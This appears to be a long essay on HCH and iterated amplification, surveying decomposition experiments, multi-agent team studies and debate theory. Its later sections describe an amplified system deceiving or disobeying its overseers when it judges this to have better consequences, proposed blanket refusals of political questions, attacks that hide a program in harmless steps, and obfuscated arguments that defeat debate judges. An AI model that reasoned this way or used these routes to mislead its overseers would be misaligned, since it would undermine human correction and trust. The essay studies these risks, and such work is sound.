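Language models could do the work for which patient volunteers had been scarce. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to split up trivia questions and look up the parts on Google, and the system got about 30% of the questions right. The research group EleutherAI later had GPT-3 work step by step through arithmetic that it couldn't do in one go. In 2021, OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on. People had to judge the results because no program could check them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a model answer each subquestion in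 a separate conversation, where it couldn't see the others. This made the written reasoning a better guide to how the model had reached its answer, but the answers were somewhat less accurate.

The purest success so far is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. With twenty discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, gave each move to a fresh call of a language model. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led the alternatives by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree with each other, then the chance of getting all s moves right is

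$$P = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}.$$

For a model that makes one mistake in a hundred, requiring a two-vote lead at each move gives a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 moves without an error. A four-vote lead gives a 99% chance of finishing a million. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If each step gets enough independent checks, a long chain of small steps needn't be fragile, and a bug like the one in Relay needn't persist through 41 players.

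These pieces were as small and separate as possible, and a few lines of code can check every move. A short textbook rule also gives the next move from any position, so MAKER didn't have to find a way to divide the puzzle.

Voting also needs a model that is right more often than wrong at every kind of step. Below that point, extra votes make the wrong answer more certain. *LEAD* (2026) found a limit of this sort on another puzzle, in which a player moves checkers past each other along a row. With 32 votes per step, OpenAI's o4-mini usually chose the right move but often failed to carry it out correctly on the board. This one weakness limited the whole system, which did only about as well as the model did at executing single moves. The paper calls this the "atomic competence barrier", and it is a small example of Wentworth's indivisible subproblem.

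Real tasks are also harder to divide because their pieces affect each other. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies how to work out value-added tax in five steps: what the product is, which country's rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and who has to pay. If errors were independent, five steps that are each 95% reliable would give the right result 77% of the time. But putting a product in the wrong category can cause errors in the next four steps. According to the paper, the true figure can be higher than 77% if errors are concentrated in the same hard cases, or lower if handing work over creates new errors. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER's voting as an example of a general design that keeps errors low at great depth, but excludes debate between models from its theory because debate messages can be persuasive and confidently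 wrong. HCH's messages would be more like debate messages than moves in a puzzle.

### Models that choose how to split

The closest working system to HCH lets a language model call copies of itself. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model's prompt and give the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes programs that cut out parts of the text, send each part to another copy with a question, and store the replies. The stored text works much like the pointers in Ought's version of strong HCH, since the model can pass it on without reading it. The copies answer directly when the recursion depth is one, but can call further copies when it is greater.

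On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. With the text in storage but no helpers, it scored 43.9. One level of helpers raised this to 58, two to 65.5, and three to 76. Ought had hoped answers would improve this way as the tree got deeper. The pieces were small and mostly independent, and the researchers could grade the answers against a key that the model didn't have while it worked.

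More levels of helpers don't always improve results. On questions about large collections of code, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder scored 66 with no helpers, 56 with one level, 54 with two and 44 with three. It often made errors in the programs it wrote, and more levels gave it more chances to make them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the newer GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of linked subproblems:

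| Type of problem | Model alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints on how to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

The model did far worse when it split the mathematics problems by itself than when it didn't split them at all. After people explained how to divide them, it did better than before. This fits Harth's suspicion that much of the difficulty lies in finding the right questions. The hints recovered the losses, so the model could handle the pieces once it had them. Amplification assumes that H knows how to divide a problem, and in these tests people did. But the designers had built the problems out of parts, so somebody was bound to know how to divide them. Someone trying to invent Hessian-free optimisation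 would not have had that advantage.

Isolating the pieces can reduce performance even in programming. *Task Decomposition for AI Control* (Sandoval, 2025) describes experiments that split coding problems into isolated subproblems, mainly to make a model's work easier to monitor. The models completed fewer problems with splitting than without it. The problems came from a simple collection with automatic tests, and Sandoval expects splitting to be useful on more complex tasks.

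*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) comes close to directly testing the case of the lawyer and the business owner. The user wants a website but doesn't know how to specify one, and the model has information about websites but not about what the user wants. The model breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and has the user choose or rank options for each. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model then writes a specification, and a second model counts how many of the user's real requirements the specification meets.

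In 37 test cases, with a language model playing the user, GPT-5 met 67% of the requirements this way, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's coding tool met 48% without asking any questions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 36% to 55%, which is the source of the study's headline gain of 54%. That comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because Gemini's coding tool scored 46% with no conversation. One real user tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the user answered more questions.

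So the owner and the lawyer can do much better than they usually do, although a third of what the owner wanted was still missing. The questions were small, but each depended heavily on earlier answers, because the system updated a running summary of the user's preferences after every answer and revised the rest of the tree. In tests on the websites' core functions, simple multiple-choice questions without this shared memory improved the score by 4.7%. Adding the memory and the changing tree, even with a small model running them, raised the gain to 11.7%. The method that Shi and colleagues tried on paid raters also restores context, by stating the overall goal and explaining why each subtask matters to it. People who build these systems for practical use seem to keep giving workers the overall context that factored cognition removes.

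### Ten thousand agents

The most impressive result from a group of AI workers came in September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can ever "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, a group of 10,000 autonomous agents found that the equations can blow up.

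The agents needed about 88 hours. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). If the agents shared the work equally, each sent 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens, as much text as a hundred long books. They tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and pooled the promising ones, according to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*.

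This shows that large groups of AI agents can do original research, but it is much weaker evidence for factored cognition. The pieces were neither small nor independent, and each agent probably knew what the group was trying to prove. With 10,000 parallel attempts, the decisive idea may also have come from one agent that saw the whole problem, like the lone solver in Wentworth's account of Relay. The arrangement resembles Yudkowsky's civilisation of long-lived researchers more than his agents who die at the end of the day.

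Software could also check the answer. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language whose software verifies each step. A mistake by any of the 10,000 agents could waste time, but it couldn't get into the final proof unnoticed. The questions amplification is meant for, such as which of two transit systems to choose, have no such check.

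## Whether a tree of well-meaning people gives well-meaning answers

Anyone who takes a transit plan from HCH has to trust the intentions behind it as well as the tree's ability. The argument for trusting those intentions is that the tree contains nobody but Hugh. However, the tree could give an answer that Hugh would hate even if the imitation is perfect, Hugh is kind and sensible, and the problem splits well enough for the tree to solve it.

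### The man in the room

Yudkowsky's critique on MIRI's website makes this point with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for responding to questions in Chinese, and people outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand it, but he worries that the man's preferences don't affect what the room says. If the room orders dinner, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order, because he doesn't know he is ordering.

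Yudkowsky thinks a person's good intentions apply only to things that person understands. He imagines good and moral people who operate the parts of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. They may write a different symbol whenever they feel morally obliged to. This freedom is useless because they can't tell from a single symbol whether the machine is working for good or evil. Christiano had once described to him people who live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers without knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano apparently found the name amusing and not unfair.

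The argument is weak in the dam example. The top Hugh knows that a town is waiting, understands all ten answers and makes the decision himself, so his concern for the town and the salmon affects the result. But suppose the question were how to run the turbines, and the tree returned a control program that no copy could follow as a whole, with a note that it works. Hugh could then apply his values only to the note.

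Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and said his case had never assumed they did. He argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, meaning some process that searches for outputs that do well by the wrong standard. He would start with weak agents that do no such searching, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing that kind of search, and repeat. On this view, the copies don't all need to understand the whole, as long as they never set up a harmful search.

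This explains why a confused tree is more likely to be useless than hostile. It doesn't explain how Hugh would recognise a harmful search, which Christiano acknowledged. In *Universality and security amplification* he conceded that a group of corrigible people need not be corrigible. By "corrigible" he meant cooperative towards the person they work for, which includes being honest, forthcoming and willing to follow instructions. In his example, one copy is asked "What does the user want?" and returns a description of the user's values. Another is asked "What behavior is best according to those values?" Both questions are innocent and both copies answer honestly, but together they form a system that optimises hard for a rough description of what the user wants. They have accidentally set up value learning, with its usual exposure to Goodhart's law, inside a scheme that was meant to avoid it.

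Eric Langlois, commenting on Christiano's work in 2018, thought people would find this sort of search easy and tempting. H repeatedly asks what an action would lead to and how good that would be, so any outcome that H overrates has a good chance of being chosen. Yudkowsky imagined an extreme version in which the tree runs a genetic algorithm that selects answers by whether the people inside it approve of them. He expected the algorithm to end up manipulating those people.

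Christiano accepted that a tree like this would be "back to square one". He wrote that avoiding this outcome takes more than a sensible human. He thought a paranoid one might conceivably avoid it, but he expected success mainly because he thought theorists would work out which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. So he supplied the extra assumption Yudkowsky had asked for, that no part of the tree does harmful optimisation, but he didn't show that a tree could satisfy it and still be powerful enough to be worth building.

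### Messages that get passed on

A harmful search can also start without anybody setting it up. Wentworth gives the example of a copy deep in the tree who abandons his question and instead writes back that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and argues for it. The copy above him has to decide whether to pass this on. Everyone is trying to help, and a helpful person would pass on an urgent warning. But the claims that get passed up the tree are the ones that most move their readers, whether or not they are true.

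The bottom level of the dam tree has 100,000 copies, so if one in 10,000 writes something like this, there will be ten such claims. Four people, one on each level in between, have to pass a claim on before the top Hugh reads it. Suppose a dull claim gets past each reader 10% of the time and a gripping one 90% of the time. If the readers judge independently, the dull claim has a 0.01% chance of reaching the top ($0.1^4$), and the gripping one has a 66% chance ($0.9^4$).

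These pass rates are invented, but the way the problem grows with depth doesn't depend on them much. In a tree with ten subquestions per person and d levels below the top, let p be the share of bottom copies who write such a claim and q the chance that a reader passes it on. The expected number that get through is

$$10^{d}\,p\,q^{\,d-1}.$$

Each extra level multiplies this expected number by 10q, so a deeper tree makes the problem worse whenever readers pass on more than one claim in ten. With p at one in 10,000 and q at 20%, the expected number is 0.016 for a tree of five levels and more than 500 for a tree of twenty. The top Hugh reads only ten answers, so long before the tree reached twenty levels there wouldn't be room for all the claims, and those that got through to him would be the most persuasive of an enormous number.

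Copies of one person are also poor checks on one another. Christiano distinguished random lapses from consistent ones. If a copy feels a destructive urge on one day in a million, the others can outvote him. But if an argument persuades one copy to sabotage the work, it will persuade all ten copies who see it. He called such an input an attack. A claim that gets past one Hugh will probably get past the next three, so the dull claim's chance of reaching the top could be between 0.01% and 10%.

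A traffic experiment shows how closely the errors of similar agents can match. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a routing tip. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who got the same tip and warning stayed near balance. The agents all reacted to the warning in much the same way, though they weren't especially gullible. Similarity does more harm in traffic than in most problems, since the best road depends on what everyone else chooses.

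Another participant in the discussion thought HCH was vulnerable mainly because it does no experiments, and suggested putting the people in a science lab. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about that version. He thought copies of himself would watch for persuasive nonsense, but he wasn't confident that this would protect them. He also expected most of them to refuse to take part in HCH. He trusted copies of other people less. He suspected that most people believe an organisation made up of copies of themselves would avoid the usual failings, and that most of them are wrong.

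### Ordinary human nature, turned up

Charlie Steiner, another writer on HCH, thinks the thing to fear is patterns that repair themselves, rather than brainwashing texts. When a reader receives a slightly damaged version of such a pattern, his ordinary habits push his answer back towards the original. Christiano's virus V, by contrast, has to arrive more or less intact, and a garbled copy might do nothing. Self-repairing patterns need no attacker and no strange text, and Steiner expects the strongest to look like ordinary human nature "turned up to 11".

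A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that Hugh is a worrier. Let $x_n$ be how alarming an answer sounds after n people have read and rewritten it, and let $x^*$ be the level of alarm that comes naturally to Hugh. Each reader moves the answer part of the way towards his own temperament:

$$x_{n+1} = x^* + k\,(x_n - x^*), \qquad 0 < k < 1.$$

If k is 0.5, only 1/32 of the difference between what the bottom copy found and what Hugh would have felt anyway remains after five readers. Whether the copies at the bottom found that the salmon were thriving or nearly extinct, the top Hugh would read almost the same worried report, even though nobody had lied or lost sight of the goal.

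Steiner's diagnosis is more hopeful than it sounds, because a change to the set-up can destroy a self-repairing pattern, while inputs that fool a classifier are almost impossible to eliminate. In this example, Hugh could tell his copies to send up only the counts, without their impressions of them, though he would first have to notice that he is a worrier.

### Questions that change the person who reads them

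In a paper for a philosophy PhD, David Udell studied the danger of adversarial questions, which he defined as questions that make a researcher change his goals so much that he stops answering in good faith. Political manifestos show that text can do this to some people. Udell thought a carefully chosen person, warned in advance, would mostly resist such questions.

Udell worried more about threats. Suppose a copy of Hugh runs an automated theorem prover and gets back a valid proof that someone will simulate many copies of him and torture them forever unless he acts in a certain way. Being careful doesn't help him, because checking the proof only confirms the threat. Nobody has come across such a proof, but people have explored only a tiny part of all possible ideas, and a huge tree would explore far more. The risk is greatest when a copy searches blindly through texts or programs, since the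 search might produce something that works against him. Udell compared this to reading library books that an enemy recommends instead of picking them at random.

After reading Steiner's comments, Udell agreed that such texts matter less as long as the tree creates no adversaries of its own. Wei Dai pointed out that an outside adversary, such as a rival AI, could search for a harmless-looking message that leads some part of the tree to produce the attack. Udell had assumed that no such rival would have access to HCH, which is plausible for a private research tool but not for a system that reads incoming email.

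### Six words at a time

The most developed defence is to limit how much anyone reads. Christiano reasoned that people could test short messages in advance. Someone who invents a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. A deliberate search for attacks would probably find them at least ten times as often as random sampling. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ possible messages would include no attack, felt unsafe assuming this for $10^{30}$, and wasn't sure where in between it would become unsafe.

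William Saunders, who wrote guides to Christiano's approach, calculated how little text this allows. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^8$ messages cover every two-word phrase, and $10^{30}$ cover every phrase of about seven words. Ordinary sentences are more predictable than random strings of words, so Udell put the safe length at about six common words. Hugh would have to receive anything longer as pointers, the short labels from Ought's version of strong HCH, and open only a small piece at a time.

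Christiano hoped that splitting questions up would make the group harder to attack than any of its members, which he called security amplification. He measured the complexity of a question Q as

$$k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q),$$

where μ(Q) is the chance that a person who makes up questions at random would come up with Q. Suppose the simplest attack on one person has complexity $k^A$, and people can split every question down to some lower complexity $k^0$. No individual then has to read anything complex enough to be an attack, so an attack on the whole group must be more complex than $k^A$. If developers build groups out of such groups, the simplest attack should keep getting more complex until nobody can find it.

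This requires every subquestion to be simpler than the question it came from. Christiano calculated that a person who writes 16 subquestions has to leave about five bits of information about the original out of each one, so that many different questions could have led to it. "How many adult salmon pass the mill each year?" does this well, since it could come from a plan for a dam, a fishing quota or a study of otters. Christiano was certain that his measure of complexity was not the right one. He later said that the splitting method he had in mind wasn't enough on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

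A tree of this kind loses a lot of ability. Christiano accepted that it would translate French badly, because no translator would ever see a whole sentence. After enough rounds it might know no French and advise the user to consult a dictionary. Saunders pointed out that if Hugh can receive only a limited set of messages, developers could write down his reply to each one and replace him with the list. People would then have to work out explicitly how to reason, in steps small enough for a lookup table, and the AI would learn that method instead of learning to reason as people do.

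In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. According to *Prize for probable problems*, half the money went to Dai, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Dai used the translation example as an analogy, suggesting that Hugh's sense of what is helpful, and of what keeps the user in control, may depend on seeing the whole situation, just as his French depends on seeing the whole sentence.

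Another $3,000 went to Langlois, who argued that keeping messages short protects each person but not the tree as a whole. A tree that can answer general questions can probably also run any program, as Elkins's demonstration at Ought suggested. An attacker could therefore hide a program in the question and have the copies carry it out in steps that are each harmless. Hackers do something similar when they take over a computer by stringing together fragments of the code already on it. Saunders added that copies who see very little would also struggle to notice such an attack.

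Yudkowsky's room has the same problem. Limiting Hugh to short messages protects his values from bad arguments by hiding the overall picture, but he needs that picture to apply his values. Longer messages let him see more, but they also expose him to arguments that could corrupt his values. A safe length may exist, but no one has shown that messages short enough to be safe are long enough for Hugh to know what he is helping to do.

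### Refusing to answer

Udell also proposed rules that would forbid Hugh from running open-ended searches and require him to reply that he can't safely answer questions about politics or decision theory. The threats come from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Further copies could read everyone's work and remove any branch that seemed corrupted, which would roughly double the computation needed. Udell wanted to ban whole areas of thought because nobody can list every dangerous idea in advance. He admitted that developers who skipped these precautions would have faster and more capable systems.

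Joe Collman, whose argument about a consequentialist Hugh came up in Shimi's account of HCH, doubted that a trained model would always follow the rules. The training data would come from people who kept to the rulebook, so it would include no case in which there was an overwhelming reason to break it. Models that would follow the rules in such a case and models that wouldn't would fit the data equally well.

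Dai objected to the refusals themselves. Many people worry that technology is advancing faster than moral and social wisdom, and they might hope for an AI that helps with both. A tree that won't discuss politics would speed up only the technology. Questions about decision theory may also be impossible to avoid, since a rival or a potential ally can raise them by making a threat or an offer. Udell was willing to leave politics out. He thought people are hopeless at it and could return to it later with a better AI that the tree had helped to design. The questions about decision theory worried him more, because researchers may need to answer some of them to finish the work on alignment.

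Refusing political questions also removes much of what made HCH attractive as a stand-in for considered judgement. Even a choice between two transit systems is political when someone has to decide which districts get the worse service. A tree that declines such questions might be very good at engineering, but it could no longer replace a model of human values.

### An employee with opinions

Even if nothing corrupts the tree, it may not do as it is told. Collman argued that HCH is an agent rather than a tool, because Hugh is an agent. The copies share Hugh's values, but they needn't share his everyday goals, because those depend on what he is able to do. A man who would never try to influence an election might do so if he had a trillion dollars, and HCH gives Hugh far more power than he has ever had.

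In Collman's deliberately contrived example, someone asks Hugh for the capital of France. Hugh knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it, so he will say "42", and so will a tree of Hughs that works as intended. The tree fails at its task because it shares people's values.

Even when less is at stake, the tree might behave like the Hugh in Shimi's example, who works on a cancer cure instead of the question he was asked. It might also mislead people whenever Hugh would, for instance if he thought they were about to do something monstrous and he had no time to convince them honestly. Developers would then have trouble checking whether the tree was aligned, because catching it in a deception would no longer prove that it was misaligned.

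Udell replied that the first such system need only be a docile research assistant. It could work on whatever people asked, however foolish, and help them design a better successor. Collman had no objection to a docile assistant, but he had seen no argument that imitation would produce one. HCH is supposed to be safe because it does what a human would do. A docile version has to depart from the human wherever the human would disobey, so it needs some other reason to be safe in those cases.

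Filtering the answers doesn't solve this. If the developers reject every reply that isn't the name of a city, Hugh will still want to get "42" out and will look for a way to do it within the rules. His incentive to deviate would also rise sharply when deviating could do the most harm. He has little reason to do it on a question about protein chemistry, but he might have an excellent reason if the answer would let someone complete an advanced AI.

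Collman's argument works best for a Hugh who always does whatever he thinks has the best consequences. Many people don't act that way. A good accountant with strong views on how her client should spend his money still does the accounts, because keeping to her role is one of her values. Developers could look for someone like her, whose disposition is close to what Christiano meant by corrigible. But accountants don't do their work with the fate of the world at stake, so her record is weak evidence of how she would act if it were.

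### Nine copies of one model

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group makes the choices its members would make alone, using language models in place of people. Each team consisted of nine copies of the same Claude model. One copy acted as project manager, splitting a programming job into eight parts and giving each part to a coder. The coders couldn't message each other, but they shared a workspace and a common goal.

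One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this exercise if missed. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient and discharge costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. Catching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so each one shows how its makers weighed lives against money.

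With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs the model wrote alone, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one and five points for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A small gap on one task is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on another.

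Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the problems they found. A single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average, but the gap fell to about four points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This statistical adjustment relies on labels from another Claude model that had access to each run's outcome, so these behaviours may explain a smaller share of the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

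Adding a group chat or having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The remedy that worked best was to have the manager write a document stating what safety required of the whole system and to make one coder safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought every model's teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. On the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained eight points short.

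This is the closest anyone has come to testing a group of copies that share the same values. Even without an attack or a persuasive message, the group often made a choice that its members would not have made alone, so their shared values did not carry over to the group. The coders differed from Hugh in that their training rewards them for staying within an assigned task, while developers could choose a Hugh who speaks up. But the coders could also see the shared workspace, while a copy in HCH sees only one question. In one variant, the researchers required coders to report any safety concern to the manager, who then decided what to do. Such reporting is the only option a copy in HCH has, and it did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

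*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios. With the shared budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Conflicting interests explain some of these results, and HCH has no such conflicts, so the size of the gap can't be applied to HCH.

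Some of the failures had little to do with conflict. In the clinic, agents had to find urgent patients an appointment before a deadline, and in some scenarios each patient's details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. When agents arranged group meals and trips, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included an unfounded claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these inventions made the results worse. They might do more damage in HCH, because the copy who reads an answer cannot see what it was based on.

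The clinic also provides the best evidence for HCH's supporters. When every agent received the same instructions, which included booking urgent patients the same day and acting on information from relatives, the success rate of the Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate without those instructions was 84.3%. Shah had argued that copies gain more than human employees from a procedure that someone works out once, and here the procedure was only a few sentences long. But the researchers wrote it after seeing what went wrong, which they could do because they knew which patients should have had an appointment.

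HCH could also copy the other successful remedy. In the strong version, one Hugh could act as safety lead, with pointers to everybody's work and the right to send any of it back. He would have the overall picture that Yudkowsky found missing. But he would also read far more than six words at a time, so a persuasive falsehood anywhere in the tree could directly reach the one person with authority over all of it.

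## Whether wrong answers can be caught within the recursion

Even with a safety lead, HCH needs a way to catch wrong answers before anyone relies on them. Theorists study this with computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace Hugh with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The algorithm represents a helper who does small tasks perfectly but can't do very large ones.

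### A claim too big for one copy

Consider the claim

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\;\; (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z).$$

Each letter is either true or false, and the symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". The claim is that x has a value such that, for every value of y, some value of z makes all three brackets true.

The copy at the top asks two subquestions, one with x set to true and one with x set to false, and answers yes if either reply is yes. Each copy on the next level tries both values of y and answers yes only if both replies are yes. Each copy on the level after that tries both values of z and needs only one yes. The eight copies at the bottom have a value for every letter and check the brackets:

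| x | y | With z true | With z false | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | fails | holds | yes |
| true | false | holds | fails | yes |
| false | true | fails | holds | yes |
| false | false | fails | fails | no |

When x is true, both values of y lead to a yes, so the claim is true. The tree used 15 copies, and each only filled in one letter or checked three brackets. The same instructions work for a claim with 50 letters, but the tree then has more than two quadrillion copies.

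A debate settles the claim along a single path. Alice, who defends the claim, sets x to true. Bob, who attacks it, sets y to false. Alice then sets z to true, and the judge checks the three brackets once. If Alice had started by setting x to false, Bob would have set y to false and won. With 50 letters, the debate takes 50 moves and one check, but the players must know which moves win.

### What each scheme could compute

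Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used formulas of this kind to show how much debate could achieve in theory. With perfect play and a polynomial number of moves, a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, did the same for other schemes, and *Weak HCH accesses EXP* improved some of the results:

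| Scheme | Problems it can solve in theory |
|---|---|
| Imitation of an unaided person | P: solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE: solvable with polynomial memory |
| Weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling | EXP: solvable in exponential time |
| Debate in which the players can cross-examine each other | NEXP: solutions checkable in exponential time |
| Strong HCH | R: solvable by some computer program |

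Each class contains those above it, and the schemes may be stronger than the table says, because the proofs give only lower limits.

Weak HCH reaches EXP because even an enormous number takes few digits to write. Suppose the top Hugh asks what state a program is in after step 1,000,000,000,000. The copy who receives this question asks about the state one step earlier and the contents of a few memory cells, then works out a single step. His helpers do the same, and so on back to the start. Strong HCH can go further because a copy can pass on a pointer to the program's whole memory, however large, and read or change one cell at a time.

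The proof for weak HCH therefore needs a tree a trillion levels deep, while the dam tree had five. A tree of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE, since one computer could work through it branch by branch and reuse its memory. Limiting the depth, which solved the fixed-point problem, also removes the extra power that weak HCH seemed to have over debate.

Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only", and commenters on Hubinger's post explained some reasons why. People can solve small cases of logic problems that theorists class as hard, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, which theorists class as easy. A task can also be easy in theory even if nobody knows how to do it. One commenter's example was printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a program can do quickly once somebody has found the proof.

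The results also assume a perfectly trained model. One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that solves such hard problems, so safety arguments about the perfect model won't apply to any real one. Another participant largely agreed, but concluded only that designers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

### Knowing what the model knows

A tree could run a model's program step by step, as in Elkins's demonstration at Ought, without any copy learning why the model gave its answer. This matters when the reason is bad. Suppose X recommends the timetable for the dam's turbines that earns the most money, and X has also calculated that the timetable will kill young salmon on their way to the sea. H and the helpers see a sensible timetable, and they will reject it only if they know about the danger to the salmon.

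In 2019 Christiano tried to define what such an overseer needs, which he called ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it is at least as well informed as any computation it has to oversee. This can't mean that it is more accurate on every question, because even a true piece of news sometimes moves a sensible person's estimate in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defined it from the point of view of a third party. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be the third party's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^1$ the overseer's, and $\mathbb{E}^2$ those that one might reasonably ascribe to the model. The overseer is better informed if

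$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[Y] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1,\mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every quantity Y and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. In other words, whatever the third party learns about the two sets of beliefs, she still trusts the overseer. If the overseer expects 5,600 salmon and the model expects 2,000, she expects about 5,600.

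One can ascribe beliefs to a model even if it doesn't state them. If a chess program plays a move, for example, one can ascribe to it the belief that the move is good. A universal overseer must know at least as much as the model under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If H is universal, X can't know that its timetable is harmful while H thinks the timetable is fine. H could still miss a harm that X also failed to foresee.

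Christiano thought that the safety of iterated amplification largely depended on whether HCH is universal, though he called his definition of universality preliminary. An AI guarding a diamond, for example, could know about a thief when its overseers did not. Universality would rule out this kind of failure.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate catches lies efficiently when the honest player knows where they are. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many there are in each half of the range, and her figures must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half again. After at most seven rounds, she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check.

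Bob can do this because he knows the right count for every part of the range. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumes both players have unlimited computing power, so he would always know these counts. For real players, the method depends on the claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that this claim had failed in debates between people. A dishonest player could build a long argument that both players knew was wrong somewhere, but the honest player couldn't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the strategy emerged naturally in the experiments, which suggests that training could also lead to it.

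Their example, which comes from Barnes, again involves primes. Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. All ten claims look plausible, and nine are true. Bob knows that one is false but can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is one in 100,000.

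If the judge requires Bob to show the flaw, Alice wins with a flawed argument. The judge could instead accept Bob's claim that there must be a flaw somewhere, but Bob could say the same about a correct argument, and the judge couldn't tell the difference.

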